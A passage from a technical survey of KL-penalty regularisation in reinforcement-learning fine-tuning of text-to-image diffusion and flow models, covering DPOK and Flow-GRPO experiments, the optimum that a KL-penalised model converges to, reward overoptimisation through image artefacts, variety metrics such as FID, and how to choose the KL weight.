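Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, added the missing term to GRPO and trained three language models on mathematics. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, did better on all six benchmarks than it did with only a penalty on each token. It solved 64% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, at least once in 16 attempts, up from 51%. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the added term on four of the six benchmarks, falling from 47% to 41% on the same competition. The correct gradient therefore does not reliably improve results in practice, and neither study tested it on images.

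### In the loss or in the reward

DPOK adds the KL penalty to the loss, alongside the policy-gradient term. The alternative is to subtract the penalty from the reward and apply the policy gradient to this penalized reward. The two methods can give different results, depending on whether the trainer computes the KL as the log-ratio of the sampled step, log(p_theta / p_pre), or with the closed-form formula using the means.

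| Form of the KL | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled log-ratio | No penalty on average | Full gradient, but noisy |
| Formula with the means | The term that DPOK keeps | Only the term that DPOK leaves out |

Tang and Munos identify the problem in the first row. Differentiating the sampled log-ratio gives grad log p_theta, which averages to zero, so the code reports a sensible KL value but does nothing to limit it. The second row follows from the derivation above. KL_t depends on x_t but not on the next sample, so including it in the reward as a plain number does not directly push the model to reduce the KL at step t. Using the formula in both places gives the full gradient.

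Including the penalty in the reward causes another problem with GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If 24 images all earn the same reward, they differ only in their KL penalties, and the division scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. Beta, the penalty's weight, cancels out, so even a tiny beta has the same effect. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, training with the KL in the reward collapsed for all three model sizes. They recommend computing the advantages from the reward alone and subtracting the KL afterwards.

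Chen and colleagues compared the two placements on WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that turns text into speech. The reward was UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5, and the held-out metric was a similar network, NISQA. They scored the results on 200 new texts:

| Training | UTMOS (reward) | NISQA (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 2.69 | 2.96 |
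| KL in the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 |
| KL in the loss (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 |

Putting the KL in the loss worked slightly better than putting it in the reward, and the reward version also began to decline late in training. The comparison used only one weight for each version, so it is weak evidence that the loss is better in general. If the code treated the KL in the reward as a plain number, that would also explain the weaker result (see the table of placements above).

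DDPO without a penalty produced noisy audio and ended with a lower reward than the model had before fine-tuning. Reward hacking would have raised the reward, so the penalty seems to have helped here by keeping training stable.

DLPO, Chen and colleagues' own method, did best. It replaces the KL penalty with the diffusion model's ordinary noise-prediction error, which it subtracts from the reward. The penalty then depends on how well the model still performs its original task and doesn't use the pretrained model's predictions.

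### How the penalty differs from clipping

DPOK uses both a KL penalty and clipping. Clipping limits only the distance from the model that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty measures the distance from the fixed pretrained model.

Suppose each iteration shifts the mean of one denoising step by 0.01 in the same direction, with sigma_t at 0.1. The KL divergence from the previous model is only 0.005 each time. But the shifts add up, and the divergence from the pretrained model grows with the square of their total. After 200 iterations, the mean has moved by 2.0 and the divergence from the pretrained model for that step is 200.

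Lee and colleagues show the same contrast in the gradient. They split the update into a term that increases the reward, a term that pulls the model towards the pretrained model and a term that pulls it towards the previous model. The pull towards the previous model is zero at the first update on a new batch, because the model has not yet changed. The pull towards the pretrained model persists across batches and is strongest when the model has moved furthest from it.

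Zhu and colleagues' method belongs to a family that trains on finished images with fresh noise added, and it compares the model with a reference model that follows it during training. They warn that if the reference follows too closely, the model can drift further with each round and exploit flaws in the reward. They therefore kept the moving reference but added a KL penalty toward the original model, which stays fixed.

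The term "KL" alone doesn't show which kind of limit a paper uses. For instance, Flow-DPPO's test uses the KL divergence from the previous model, so it still allows the same drift.

### DPOK's experiments

Fan and colleagues' main experiments used the single-prompt setup described earlier, with ImageReward as the reward. The four prompts tested colour ("A green colored rabbit"), composition ("A cat and a dog"), counting ("Four wolves in the park") and location ("A dog on the moon"). Each run used a reward weight of 10 and a KL weight of 0.01.

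With these weights, one point of ImageReward offsets 1,000 units of divergence. Shifting each of the 16,384 numbers by just 5% of sigma_t at each of 50 steps adds slightly more than 1,000 units, so the penalty is not negligible. This conversion is only approximate if the code measures the distance between noise estimates, as Chen and colleagues report.

The supervised baseline was fine-tuned on 20,000 images generated by the original model, the same number used for reinforcement learning, with each image weighted by its reward. It also had a KL penalty. The reinforcement learning models reached higher ImageReward scores on all four prompts. They also had better aesthetic scores, whereas supervised training sometimes lowered the aesthetic score below that of the original model.

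Eight people then compared the two methods. For each prompt, the researchers generated 40 images per model and showed the raters two anonymous sets of four, made from the same random seeds. On average, the raters preferred the images from reinforcement learning, both for how well they matched the prompt and for image quality. This is better evidence than the automatic scores, since people can notice faults that ImageReward misses. But both methods included a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

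The runs with many prompts have a similar limitation. Fan and colleagues trained one model on 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and another on 183 from DrawBench, a collection of difficult test prompts. They cut the KL weight to 0.001, added a value function and generated 50,000 images per run. Then they scored 30 images for each prompt:

| Prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic before | Aesthetic after |
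|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The reward rose by 0.33 and the aesthetic score held steady. Under ImageReward's formula, that gain means a person would prefer the new image about 58% of the time. However, there was no run without the penalty for comparison. The MS-COCO model also generated only about 480 images per prompt, compared with 20,000 in the single-prompt runs, so it may not have trained long enough for reward hacking to appear.

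Only one experiment isolates the penalty's effect. Fan and colleagues trained one model with the penalty and one without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", then scored 50 images from each. The model trained with the penalty had high ImageReward and aesthetic scores, while some rabbits from the other model had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

The penalty should prevent this kind of damage, but the result covers only one prompt and one KL weight, and the human raters did not judge these images. Hong and colleagues found that the aesthetic predictor, the held-out metric here, is poor at detecting distorted shapes. Other prompts may need the penalty less. Black and colleagues trained on four prompts without a KL penalty and reported overoptimisation only for the wolves.

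The experiment supports the claim that a KL penalty can prevent visible damage without giving up the reward, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. In a more recent test in *iADD* (2026), a DPOK-style penalty made training more robust to reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL term.

### Why the penalty helped less in supervised fine-tuning

The rabbit experiment also included supervised fine-tuning with and without a penalty. There the penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward.

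Fan and colleagues tried two versions of this penalty, both derived from KL(p_pre || p_theta), the opposite order from DPOK's. The first, KL-D, adds a constant gamma to every image's reward before using it as a weight. With gamma at 2, two images with rewards of 2 and 1 get weights of 4 and 3, so training moves closer to plain imitation of the pretrained model's images. The second, KL-O, leaves the rewards unchanged and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' predictions of the clean image.

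The experiments tested gamma from 0.1 to 5. KL-D raised the aesthetic score slightly but did little to improve visible quality, even at large gamma values, and tended to lower ImageReward. KL-O was better at reducing oversaturated colours, but large gamma values lowered ImageReward considerably. Reinforcement learning had achieved high aesthetic and ImageReward scores at once, but no setting with either penalty did.

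The derivation of KL-O has a gap because it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, for which the inequality fails in general. For example, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are each 1, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. The step holds on average if the pretrained model's predictions are unbiased for its own images. Otherwise the bound needs a factor of 2, which mainly changes the meaning of gamma.

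DPOK attributes the penalty's weaker effect in supervised training to the images on which the divergence is measured, a fixed set from the pretrained model. If the fine-tuned model starts producing oversaturated rabbits, those images are not in the set, so the penalty affects them only indirectly. DPOK generates new images in every round and measures the divergence along the trajectories that produced them, so the penalty applies to the oversaturated rabbits as soon as they appear.

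The order of the two distributions probably matters as well. Suppose 10% of the fine-tuned model's images are of a kind that the pretrained model produces once in a million, and the rest are unchanged. KL(p_theta || p_pre) is about 1.06, but KL(p_pre || p_theta) is only about 0.11, because it averages over the pretrained model's images, which almost never include the new kind.

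## What a KL-penalised model converges to

DPOK's reward term moves the model toward images with higher reward, while its KL penalty keeps the model close to the pretrained one. The distribution of finished images that best balances the two has an exact formula, so one can work out the optimum for a given reward and KL weight before training.

### The tilted distribution

Take a single prompt. For any distribution p over finished images, the objective is

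J(p) = sum over x of p(x) r(x) − beta × KL(p || p_pre)

Now define the tilted distribution

p*(x) = p_pre(x) exp(r(x) / beta) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_pre(x) exp(r(x) / beta) over all images, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = beta log(p*(x) / p_pre(x)) + beta log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

J(p) = beta log Z − beta × KL(p || p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*. The best model is therefore p*, and any other model falls short by beta times its divergence from p*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that KL-penalised training amounts to fitting a fixed target. The reward, beta and the pretrained model determine that target before the first update.

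Nobody can compute Z for real images, but it cancels when one compares two of them:

p*(x1) / p*(x2) = p_pre(x1) / p_pre(x2) × exp((r(x1) − r(x2)) / beta)

Each time the reward gap between two images grows by beta, the odds of the model generating the higher-reward image rather than the other increase by a factor of about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these odds, and neither does doubling both the rewards and beta.

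DPOK penalises the KL divergence between whole denoising trajectories, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images. The two divergences can be equal at the optimum, because a model can change how often it produces each image while keeping the pretrained model's distribution over the trajectories that lead to that image. The starting noise can prevent this, as explained below.

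### Photographs, paintings and artefacts

Suppose that for some prompt the pretrained model produces photographs 90% of the time, paintings 9.99% of the time and broken images 0.01% of the time. The reward model gives photographs a score of 5, paintings 6 and broken images 9.

At beta = 1, with rewards measured relative to photographs, the unnormalised weights are 0.9 for photographs, 0.0999 × e = 0.27 for paintings and 0.0001 × e^4 = 0.0055 for artefacts. Dividing each by their sum, 1.18, gives the shares in the table. The other rows follow the same way.

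| Beta | Photographs | Paintings | Artefacts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 5.10 |
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 0.07% | 5.16 |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.5% | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 38% | 15% | 6.00 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 51% | 7.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99% | 8.98 |

At beta = 1, a user would rarely see an artefact, but at beta = 0.25 they would see almost nothing else. The average reward keeps rising as beta falls, so it can't be used to tell which values of beta are acceptable.

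According to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, two images become equally common when beta equals the gap in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their pretrained probabilities. As beta falls, paintings overtake photographs at 1 / log(9) = 0.46, and artefacts do so soon after, at 4 / log(9,000) = 0.44. No value of beta produces mostly paintings. Their share peaks at about 38%, near beta = 0.5, where 15% of the images are already artefacts.

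Rarity offers less protection than one might expect, because the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm. For producing nothing but one-in-10,000 artefacts, the penalty is at most beta times log(10,000), or 9.2 beta. If the artefacts were a hundred times rarer, one in a million, they would still overtake photographs at a beta of 0.29. If the reward model overrated them by another 4 points at their original frequency, the threshold would double to 0.88.

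The penalty also never removes an exploit completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum is unique and gives a share above zero to every option that the reference model allows. This guards against collapse, as the paper says, but it also preserves artefacts. Even at beta = 1, their share is 46 times what it was in the pretrained model. The formula depends only on the image's reward and its pretrained probability, not on whether the reward is correct.

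Reversing the order of the two distributions makes this example much worse. For a penalty of beta × KL(p_pre || p), GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different optimum:

p(x) = beta p_pre(x) / (L − r(x))

where L is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With beta = 1, artefacts then make up 74% of the images instead of 0.5%. As with the penalties in DPOK's supervised fine-tuning, this order charges little for adding a new kind of image.

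### Rewards with no ceiling

In the example, a large enough beta keeps the artefacts rare. Some reward errors defeat every beta. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.)

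Suppose the pretrained model's chance of producing an image that scores above x is 1/x². Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million images. A model that produces such an image once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is about 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.00000001), or roughly 0.01. If the model instead produces images that score above a million, one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence drops below 0.0002. The other 99,999 images are no better than before. The average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. A hard cap on the divergence fails for the same reason.

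With a light tail, the trick requires much more divergence. If the chance of a score above x were exp(−x), producing a 10,000-point image once in a thousand attempts would raise the average score by the same 10 points but add about 10 units of divergence. A heavy tail makes the tilted distribution's normalising constant Z infinite for every beta, so no optimum exists.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering beta raises true quality without limit if the reward is true quality plus an error independent of it, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The artefacts above violate the independence assumption, because the scorer overrates the worst images most. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality either.

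They also measured the rewards that two language reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Texts found by adversarial search were not useful exploits, because producing the best one 1% of the time would have increased the divergence by 13 units and the reward by less than 0.03 points.

Most image rewards are probably safe from the catastrophic version as well, because they are bounded. GenEval and OCR scores cannot exceed 1, the JPEG file size of an image with fixed dimensions has a maximum, and the aesthetic predictor is linear in a vector of fixed norm. But a bound rules out only the catastrophic version. In the photograph example, the reward never exceeded 9, and the optimum at a beta of 0.25 was still 99% artefacts.

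### Few styles at a small beta

The ratio rule also affects variety among good images. If two images are equally likely under the pretrained model and one scores 0.1 higher, a beta of 1 makes the higher-scoring image about 1.1 times as common as the other. At a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. The target then consists almost entirely of the highest-scoring images, so a model that has lost its variety may have correctly reached its target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to maximising expected reward. The KL term counteracts this pressure but needs careful tuning to work.

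Others blame the direction of the KL divergence. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, argue that reinforcement learning minimises a divergence that favours a single peak of the target, and they train with the opposite direction to cover all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues counter this kind of argument by saying that the direction matters mainly for models too simple to match the target. A flexible model can match the target by minimising either divergence, so if the target has one peak, the model will too.

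The image results don't settle the dispute. The expectation-maximisation method scored 8.04 for aesthetics and 0.53 for diversity, compared with 6.83 and 0.48 for DDPO and 5.40 and 0.65 for the pretrained model. But DDPO has no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective rewards diversity. Both explanations could also apply to the same run, since a model that hasn't reached its target may be missing peaks that the target contains.

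The penalty should work very well when many images have the same reward. Every image that fully passes a GenEval check scores 1, and images with equal rewards keep their pretrained proportions at any positive beta. The optimum for a small beta is therefore close to the pretrained model's distribution over successful images, including their ordinary backgrounds. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't favour those backgrounds over blurred ones.

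### The starting noise

A denoising model starts from random noise, x_T, whose distribution training doesn't change. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this fixed starting distribution can prevent a model with a per-step KL penalty from reaching the tilted distribution, even with perfect optimisation.

However, the model can only tilt the distribution of images that follow from each starting noise. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee and colleagues) gives the ideal distribution at every noise level, replacing the reward with the expected value of the partly denoised image. At the noisiest level, this distribution favours starting noise that is likely to lead to high-reward images, but the sampler draws such noise no more often than any other.

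Suppose that a rewarded kind of picture makes up 10% of the pretrained model's output, and that reward and beta together multiply its odds by 10. The tilted distribution would raise its share to 53%. Now suppose that half of all starting noises lead to this picture 18% of the time and the other half only 2%. Tilting each half separately gives 69% and 17%, which average to 43%. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, so tilting has no effect and the share stays at 10%. With two kinds of picture, the bias always leaves the rewarded kind rarer than it would be under the tilted distribution, whether it is an exploit or a real improvement.

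The bias disappears if the sampler adds enough noise during sampling that the final image no longer depends on x_T. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues is memoryless when the steps are small, and DPOK's derivation assumes that sampler, so the bias is probably minor in DPOK. The deterministic samplers that most people use with diffusion and flow-matching models are not memoryless.

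For a flow-matching model, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' schedule corresponds to s_t = sqrt(2) × sqrt(t / (1 − t)) in the notation used earlier for Flow-GRPO. This is a noise setting of a = 1.41, twice the 0.7 used by Liu and colleagues, who found that values above 1.0 ruined their images. The schedule's noise is infinite at the start, which a sampler with 10 steps can't handle well. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports having to clip the schedule near the initial noise and take smaller steps.

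Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also prove that only their memoryless schedule lets users switch to another sampler after training, such as a deterministic one, and still get the tilted distribution. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a model fine-tuned with a schedule that isn't memoryless is tied to that schedule. Flow-GRPO's users generate images with the deterministic sampler, so they aren't guaranteed the tilted distribution, although the improvement did carry over in practice. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues illustrate the bias with a one-dimensional model, which doesn't show how large it is for a text-to-image model.

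### What DPOK's weights ask for

The single-prompt DPOK runs of Fan and colleagues have an effective beta (KL weight divided by reward weight) of 0.001. For their runs with many prompts it is 0.0001, if the reward weight stayed the same.

ImageReward's scale gives a basis for choosing beta, because a lead of d points means that the odds of a person preferring the image are exp(d) to 1. At a beta of 1, two images that were equally common before training would therefore appear in proportion to how often people prefer each one. With a lead of 0.1, people prefer the higher-scoring image only 52.5% of the time, but at an effective beta of 0.001 the optimal model would favour it by odds of 10^43 to 1. An artefact that scored 0.1 above the good images would dominate the output even if the pretrained model produced it only once in 10^42 attempts.

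The rabbit images from Fan and colleagues' KL-penalised model looked fine, so the model was presumably far from this optimum. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples, and a one-in-a-million artefact has about a 2% chance of appearing in 20,000 images from the pretrained model. Training can reach such images only gradually, as each update makes slightly stranger ones more likely.

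The tilted distribution is therefore a poor prediction of what a run like DPOK's will produce, and DPOK's good results are weak evidence that its optimum is safe. Those results come from a model after 10,000 updates, and the penalty's pull towards the pretrained model can prevent reward hacking for a while even when the optimum is terrible.

### The pretrained model's habits

An image's probability under the tilted distribution depends on its reward and on its probability under the pretrained model. The pretrained probabilities come from the training data and reflect most of what the model learned about anatomy, light and perspective, none of which a text-recognition reward measures. They are also higher for whatever was overrepresented on the web.

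The pretrained model drew whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", an error of this sort that Fan and colleagues' training with ImageReward corrected. A strong enough penalty would have prevented the correction. Suppose the pretrained model drew flowers 5% of the time and that they scored 1.7 points more than the whiskey. (Fan and colleagues don't report these figures.) The optimal model would then draw flowers 7% of the time at a beta of 5, and 61% of the time at a beta of 0.5. DPOK's effective beta was 0.001, so small that the penalty had little effect on the correction.

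He and colleagues make a related complaint about images that score equally well. If the pretrained model almost never draws one of them, that image stays just as rare relative to the others at the optimum, however high the score. For the same reason, the optimum does not restore variety that classifier-free guidance has already removed.

The problem is clearest with difficult prompts. Suppose the pretrained model draws a dolphin riding a bike once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At the optimum, successes make up half of the output when beta is 1 / log(1,000,000), or about 0.07. At the same beta, an equally rare artefact that wrongly receives a reward of 1 would be as common as the real dolphins. Lowering beta makes both more common and raising it makes both rarer, so telling them apart requires information from outside the formula, such as a second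 scorer or a person looking at the pictures.

With "Four roses", that person also has to know what the user meant. For someone designing a bourbon advertisement, the pretrained model was right.

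## Choosing the KL weight

Training with a given beta would eventually reach the tilted distribution, but real runs stop well short of it, so trainers have to choose beta by experiment. They train the same model with several values of beta and compare each run's gain in reward with its loss in fidelity, meaning realism, agreement with the prompt and variety.

The gain in proxy reward is easy to measure because training already computes that reward. It only has to be measured on prompts not used in training, with the sampler that users will run. The losses are harder to measure because no single score covers all of them.

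### Scores that played no part in training

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval or OCR prompts, then scored it on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, using four images per prompt. Most of these prompts have little to do with the training task, so lower scores mean that training has made the model worse outside that task.

As in Hong and colleagues' HPS run, a scorer similar to the reward can fail to show the damage. After GenEval training with no KL penalty, CLIPScore rose from 28.2 to 28.5, while HPSv3, the third version of the Human Preference Score, fell from 9.70 to 6.91. CLIPScore measures how well CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt agree. It mostly reflects whether the right things are in the picture, and GenEval rewards much the same property.

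The score on another task is a useful check too. In the OCR run without a penalty, the GenEval score dropped from 0.63 to 0.57.

Published scores for the pretrained model are an unreliable baseline because they differ between papers. He et al. report an aesthetic score of 5.07 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench, while Zhu et al. report 5.39 for the same model and prompt set. This 0.32 gap is as large as some of the KL penalty effects reported below. Anyone fine-tuning the model therefore needs to score the pretrained version with their own code, seeds and sampler settings.

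Sampler settings can shift the results as much as beta does. Zhu and colleagues took one model trained on OCR and changed only the guidance weight at sampling time. Raising it from no guidance to 3.0 lowered the OCR score from 0.92 to 0.87 and raised the ImageReward score from 0.87 to 1.04. If guidance also varies in a sweep over beta, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### Measuring variety

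All of these scorers look at one image at a time, so they can't detect that a model has started to draw the same picture over and over. He and colleagues' average distance between DINOv3 embeddings can. For a group of images from one prompt, with embeddings e_i, the formula is

variety = mean over all pairs i ≠ j of [1 − (e_i · e_j) / (|e_i| |e_j|)]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If all the images have the same embedding, every term is zero. The pretrained model scored 21.84, apparently multiplied by 100, so the average distance is about 0.22.

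Sets of images that differ in diversity can have the same average pairwise distance. Suppose four images consist of two pairs of duplicates, and each image is 0.3 away from both images in the other pair. Four of the six distances are 0.3 and the other two are zero, so the mean is 0.2. Four different images that are all 0.2 apart have the same mean.

Variety can fall because the model has improved. If the prompt asks for a red car beside a green bench and the pretrained model often leaves out the bench, a fine-tuned model that always draws both will produce more similar images. Broken images can also differ a lot from each other, so a variety score is meaningful only alongside a quality score and the images themselves.

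Another approach is to compare the whole distribution of images with the pretrained model's. The best-known measure of this kind, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), describes each set of images by the mean and covariance of their features in an image-recognition network:

FID = ||m_1 − m_2||² + trace(C_1 + C_2 − 2 (C_1 C_2)^(1/2))

where m is the mean and C the covariance. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that FID penalises any change from the pretrained model, including the change of style that the trainer wanted. They propose a spectral distance, which compares only the spread:

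spectral distance = sum over i of (lambda_1i − lambda_2i)²

Here the lambdas are the eigenvalues of the two covariances (the variances along each set's own principal directions), in order of size.

An example with two features shows how FID and spectral distance differ. Suppose the pretrained model's features have variances of 4 and 1. One fine-tuned model keeps these variances but shifts the mean by 3, as a model with a new style might. Its FID is 9 and its spectral distance is 0. Another keeps the mean but reduces the variances to 1 and 0.25, which halves the standard deviations. Its spectral distance is 9.6 but its FID is only 1.25, so by FID it is closer to the pretrained model than the first model is.

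The spectral distance has the opposite weakness, since a model that draws varied pictures of the wrong thing can get a perfect score. It also needs many images. Jena and colleagues used 40 prompts with 50 images each, for 2,000 images in a space of 2,048 features. Even when all the images are pooled, at least 49 eigenvalues are zero for any model. The average pairwise distance is cruder but works with a handful of images.

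### Asking people

Human comparison remains the best check on realism, because the common scorers are poor at detecting broken limbs and bent objects. Jena and colleagues collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 participants comparing their own method with unregularised reward training. They reported diversity, image quality and agreement with the prompt separately, which is worth copying because a model can produce better images but less variety, and a single overall vote would mix the two. People need to see several images per prompt from each model to judge diversity.

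The number of votes limits how small a difference the study can detect. With 100 votes, the standard error for a true tie is about 5 percentage points, so a 55% result is very weak evidence of a real preference. Putting 55% two standard errors from a tie takes about 400 votes, and more if the same few people or prompts supply most of them.

### The same reward with and without a penalty

Flow-GRPO provides the clearest evidence that a penalty can be nearly free in terms of final reward. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty. The task scores below come from test prompts for each task and the rest from DrawBench, as Zhu and colleagues reproduce them:

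| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| OCR | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| OCR | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

Both GenEval models reached 0.95 on the proxy reward, but their ImageReward scores differed by 0.59. Under ImageReward's formula, that gap means a person would prefer the penalised model's image about 64% of the time. The penalised model also scored higher on ImageReward than the pretrained model, while the unpenalised model scored well below it.

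The penalised runs took longer to reach the same final scores as the unpenalised runs. The aesthetic score still fell in all four runs, though by less with the penalty.

Liu and colleagues also trained on PickScore. Without a KL penalty, variety collapsed, and images from different random seeds came out much alike. The held-out quality scores did not reveal this, because they held up with or without the penalty. A preference model used as the reward is already close to most of the usual quality metrics, so a separate measure of variety is essential.

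### Equal training steps

Someone with a fixed budget needs a different comparison. He and colleagues stopped their runs after the same number of steps, 600 for OCR and 2,000 for GenEval. All four fine-tuned models below used GRPO without dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation:

| Run | Task score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
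| OCR, beta = 0 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, beta = 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GenEval, beta = 0 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, beta = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

In the OCR run, the penalty reduced the gain by 0.06 out of a possible 0.34, or about a sixth, but kept HPSv3 and variety close to the pretrained model's. In the GenEval run, it reduced the gain by 0.13 out of a possible 0.31, or about two fifths. It also prevented more damage in that run, since the unpenalised model had lost more than a quarter of its variety.

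The same beta was therefore a good trade-off for one task and a poor one for the other, even though the model was the same and both rewards were between 0 and 1. The table gives a single result per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so I would not read much into the rise from 9.70 to 9.89. But the fall to 6.91 is too big to dismiss.

A KL weight that protects quality may still fail to protect variety. He and colleagues also tested DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that trains on finished images with fresh noise added, using GenEval as the reward. With a KL weight of 0.04, HPSv3 rose to 11.51 after 400 steps, well above the pretrained model, while variety fell from 21.84 to 13.87. Without the penalty, variety was 11.78 at the same point. After 1,200 steps with the penalty, the GenEval score had improved from 0.72 to 0.90, HPSv3 was 10.04, still above the pretrained level, and variety was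 13.70. The penalty kept the quality score up but prevented only a small part of the loss in variety, which is consistent with this direction of the KL only lightly penalizing a model that stops producing some kinds of image.

### Skills the pretrained model lacks

A penalty is most expensive when the trainer wants something that the pretrained model can hardly do. He and colleagues trained the same model to draw between one and nine objects and then tested it on ten and eleven as well:

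| Run, 2,000 steps | Trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| beta = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| beta = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| beta = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

On the counts used in training, a beta of 0.01 kept 57% of the improvement, while a beta of 0.04 kept only 27%. He et al. attribute this to the penalty keeping the model close to a reference model that can't count.

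The last two columns, for ten and eleven objects, complicate that reading. There, the model trained at 0.01 did practically as well as the one with no penalty, so the latter's extra 21 points on the trained counts did not carry over to higher ones. At 0.04, accuracy on these higher counts fell too.

The penalty also may not have made good counting unattainable. Suppose the reward gives partial credit, so that drawing eight objects instead of nine loses only 0.11. At a beta of 0.04, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of nine over eight by exp(0.11 / 0.04), or about 16. If the pretrained model drew nine objects 28% of the time and eight otherwise, the optimal model would draw nine about 86% of the time. The run reached 0.41. If the code weights the reward and the KL as the formula does, the penalty mostly slowed learning, and a longer run might have closed part of the gap. The comparison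 doesn't include image quality or variety for these models, so it shows how much the penalty lowered the counting score but not whether it had benefits.

### Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL

Jena and colleagues found in 2024 that a KL weight that worked well for one model could be useless for another. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on two rewards, HPSv2 and PickScore, with KL weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. SDXL produced high-quality images at a weight of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and produced its best-looking images at 0.1.

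Since 0.1 was the smallest weight tested, the best value for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be lower. The two models also used different samplers and guidance weights, so the difference may not come from the networks alone.

It is odd that images break down at a high KL weight, because a very large weight should return the pretrained model, which makes good pictures. The failure must come from the optimisation, not the objective. A likely cause is that the pull toward the pretrained model was too strong for the learning rate, so each update overshot. The learning rate is therefore the first thing to check when this happens.

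These runs used reward gradients instead of a policy gradient, in the one-step form of Clark and colleagues' DRaFT. The KL term was a squared difference between noise estimates, and its gradient also passed only through the last sampling step. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps determine which kind of image appears. A penalty whose gradient comes only from the last step is therefore poorly suited to preserving variety. Their results provide little evidence about how well DPOK's penalty, which applies to every step, would preserve it.

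Testing several weights also takes a lot of compute with policy-gradient methods. Each weight in the sweep needed its own four-hour run on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so eight weights for two models and two rewards come to 1,024 GPU-hours. Policy-gradient runs usually take more compute. He et al. report about 49 seconds per update on eight A800 GPUs, so one 2,000-step run takes around 218 GPU-hours.

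### Why beta can't be copied from another paper

A beta taken from a published run usually doesn't work, even for the same pretrained model, because the right value depends on choices that are often found only in the code, not in the paper.

The right KL weight, beta, depends most obviously on the reward's scale. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.279 on HPSv2.1 and 9.70 on HPSv3. An improvement of a few hundredths is substantial on HPSv2.1 but negligible on HPSv3, so the same beta constrains training far more with HPSv2.1.

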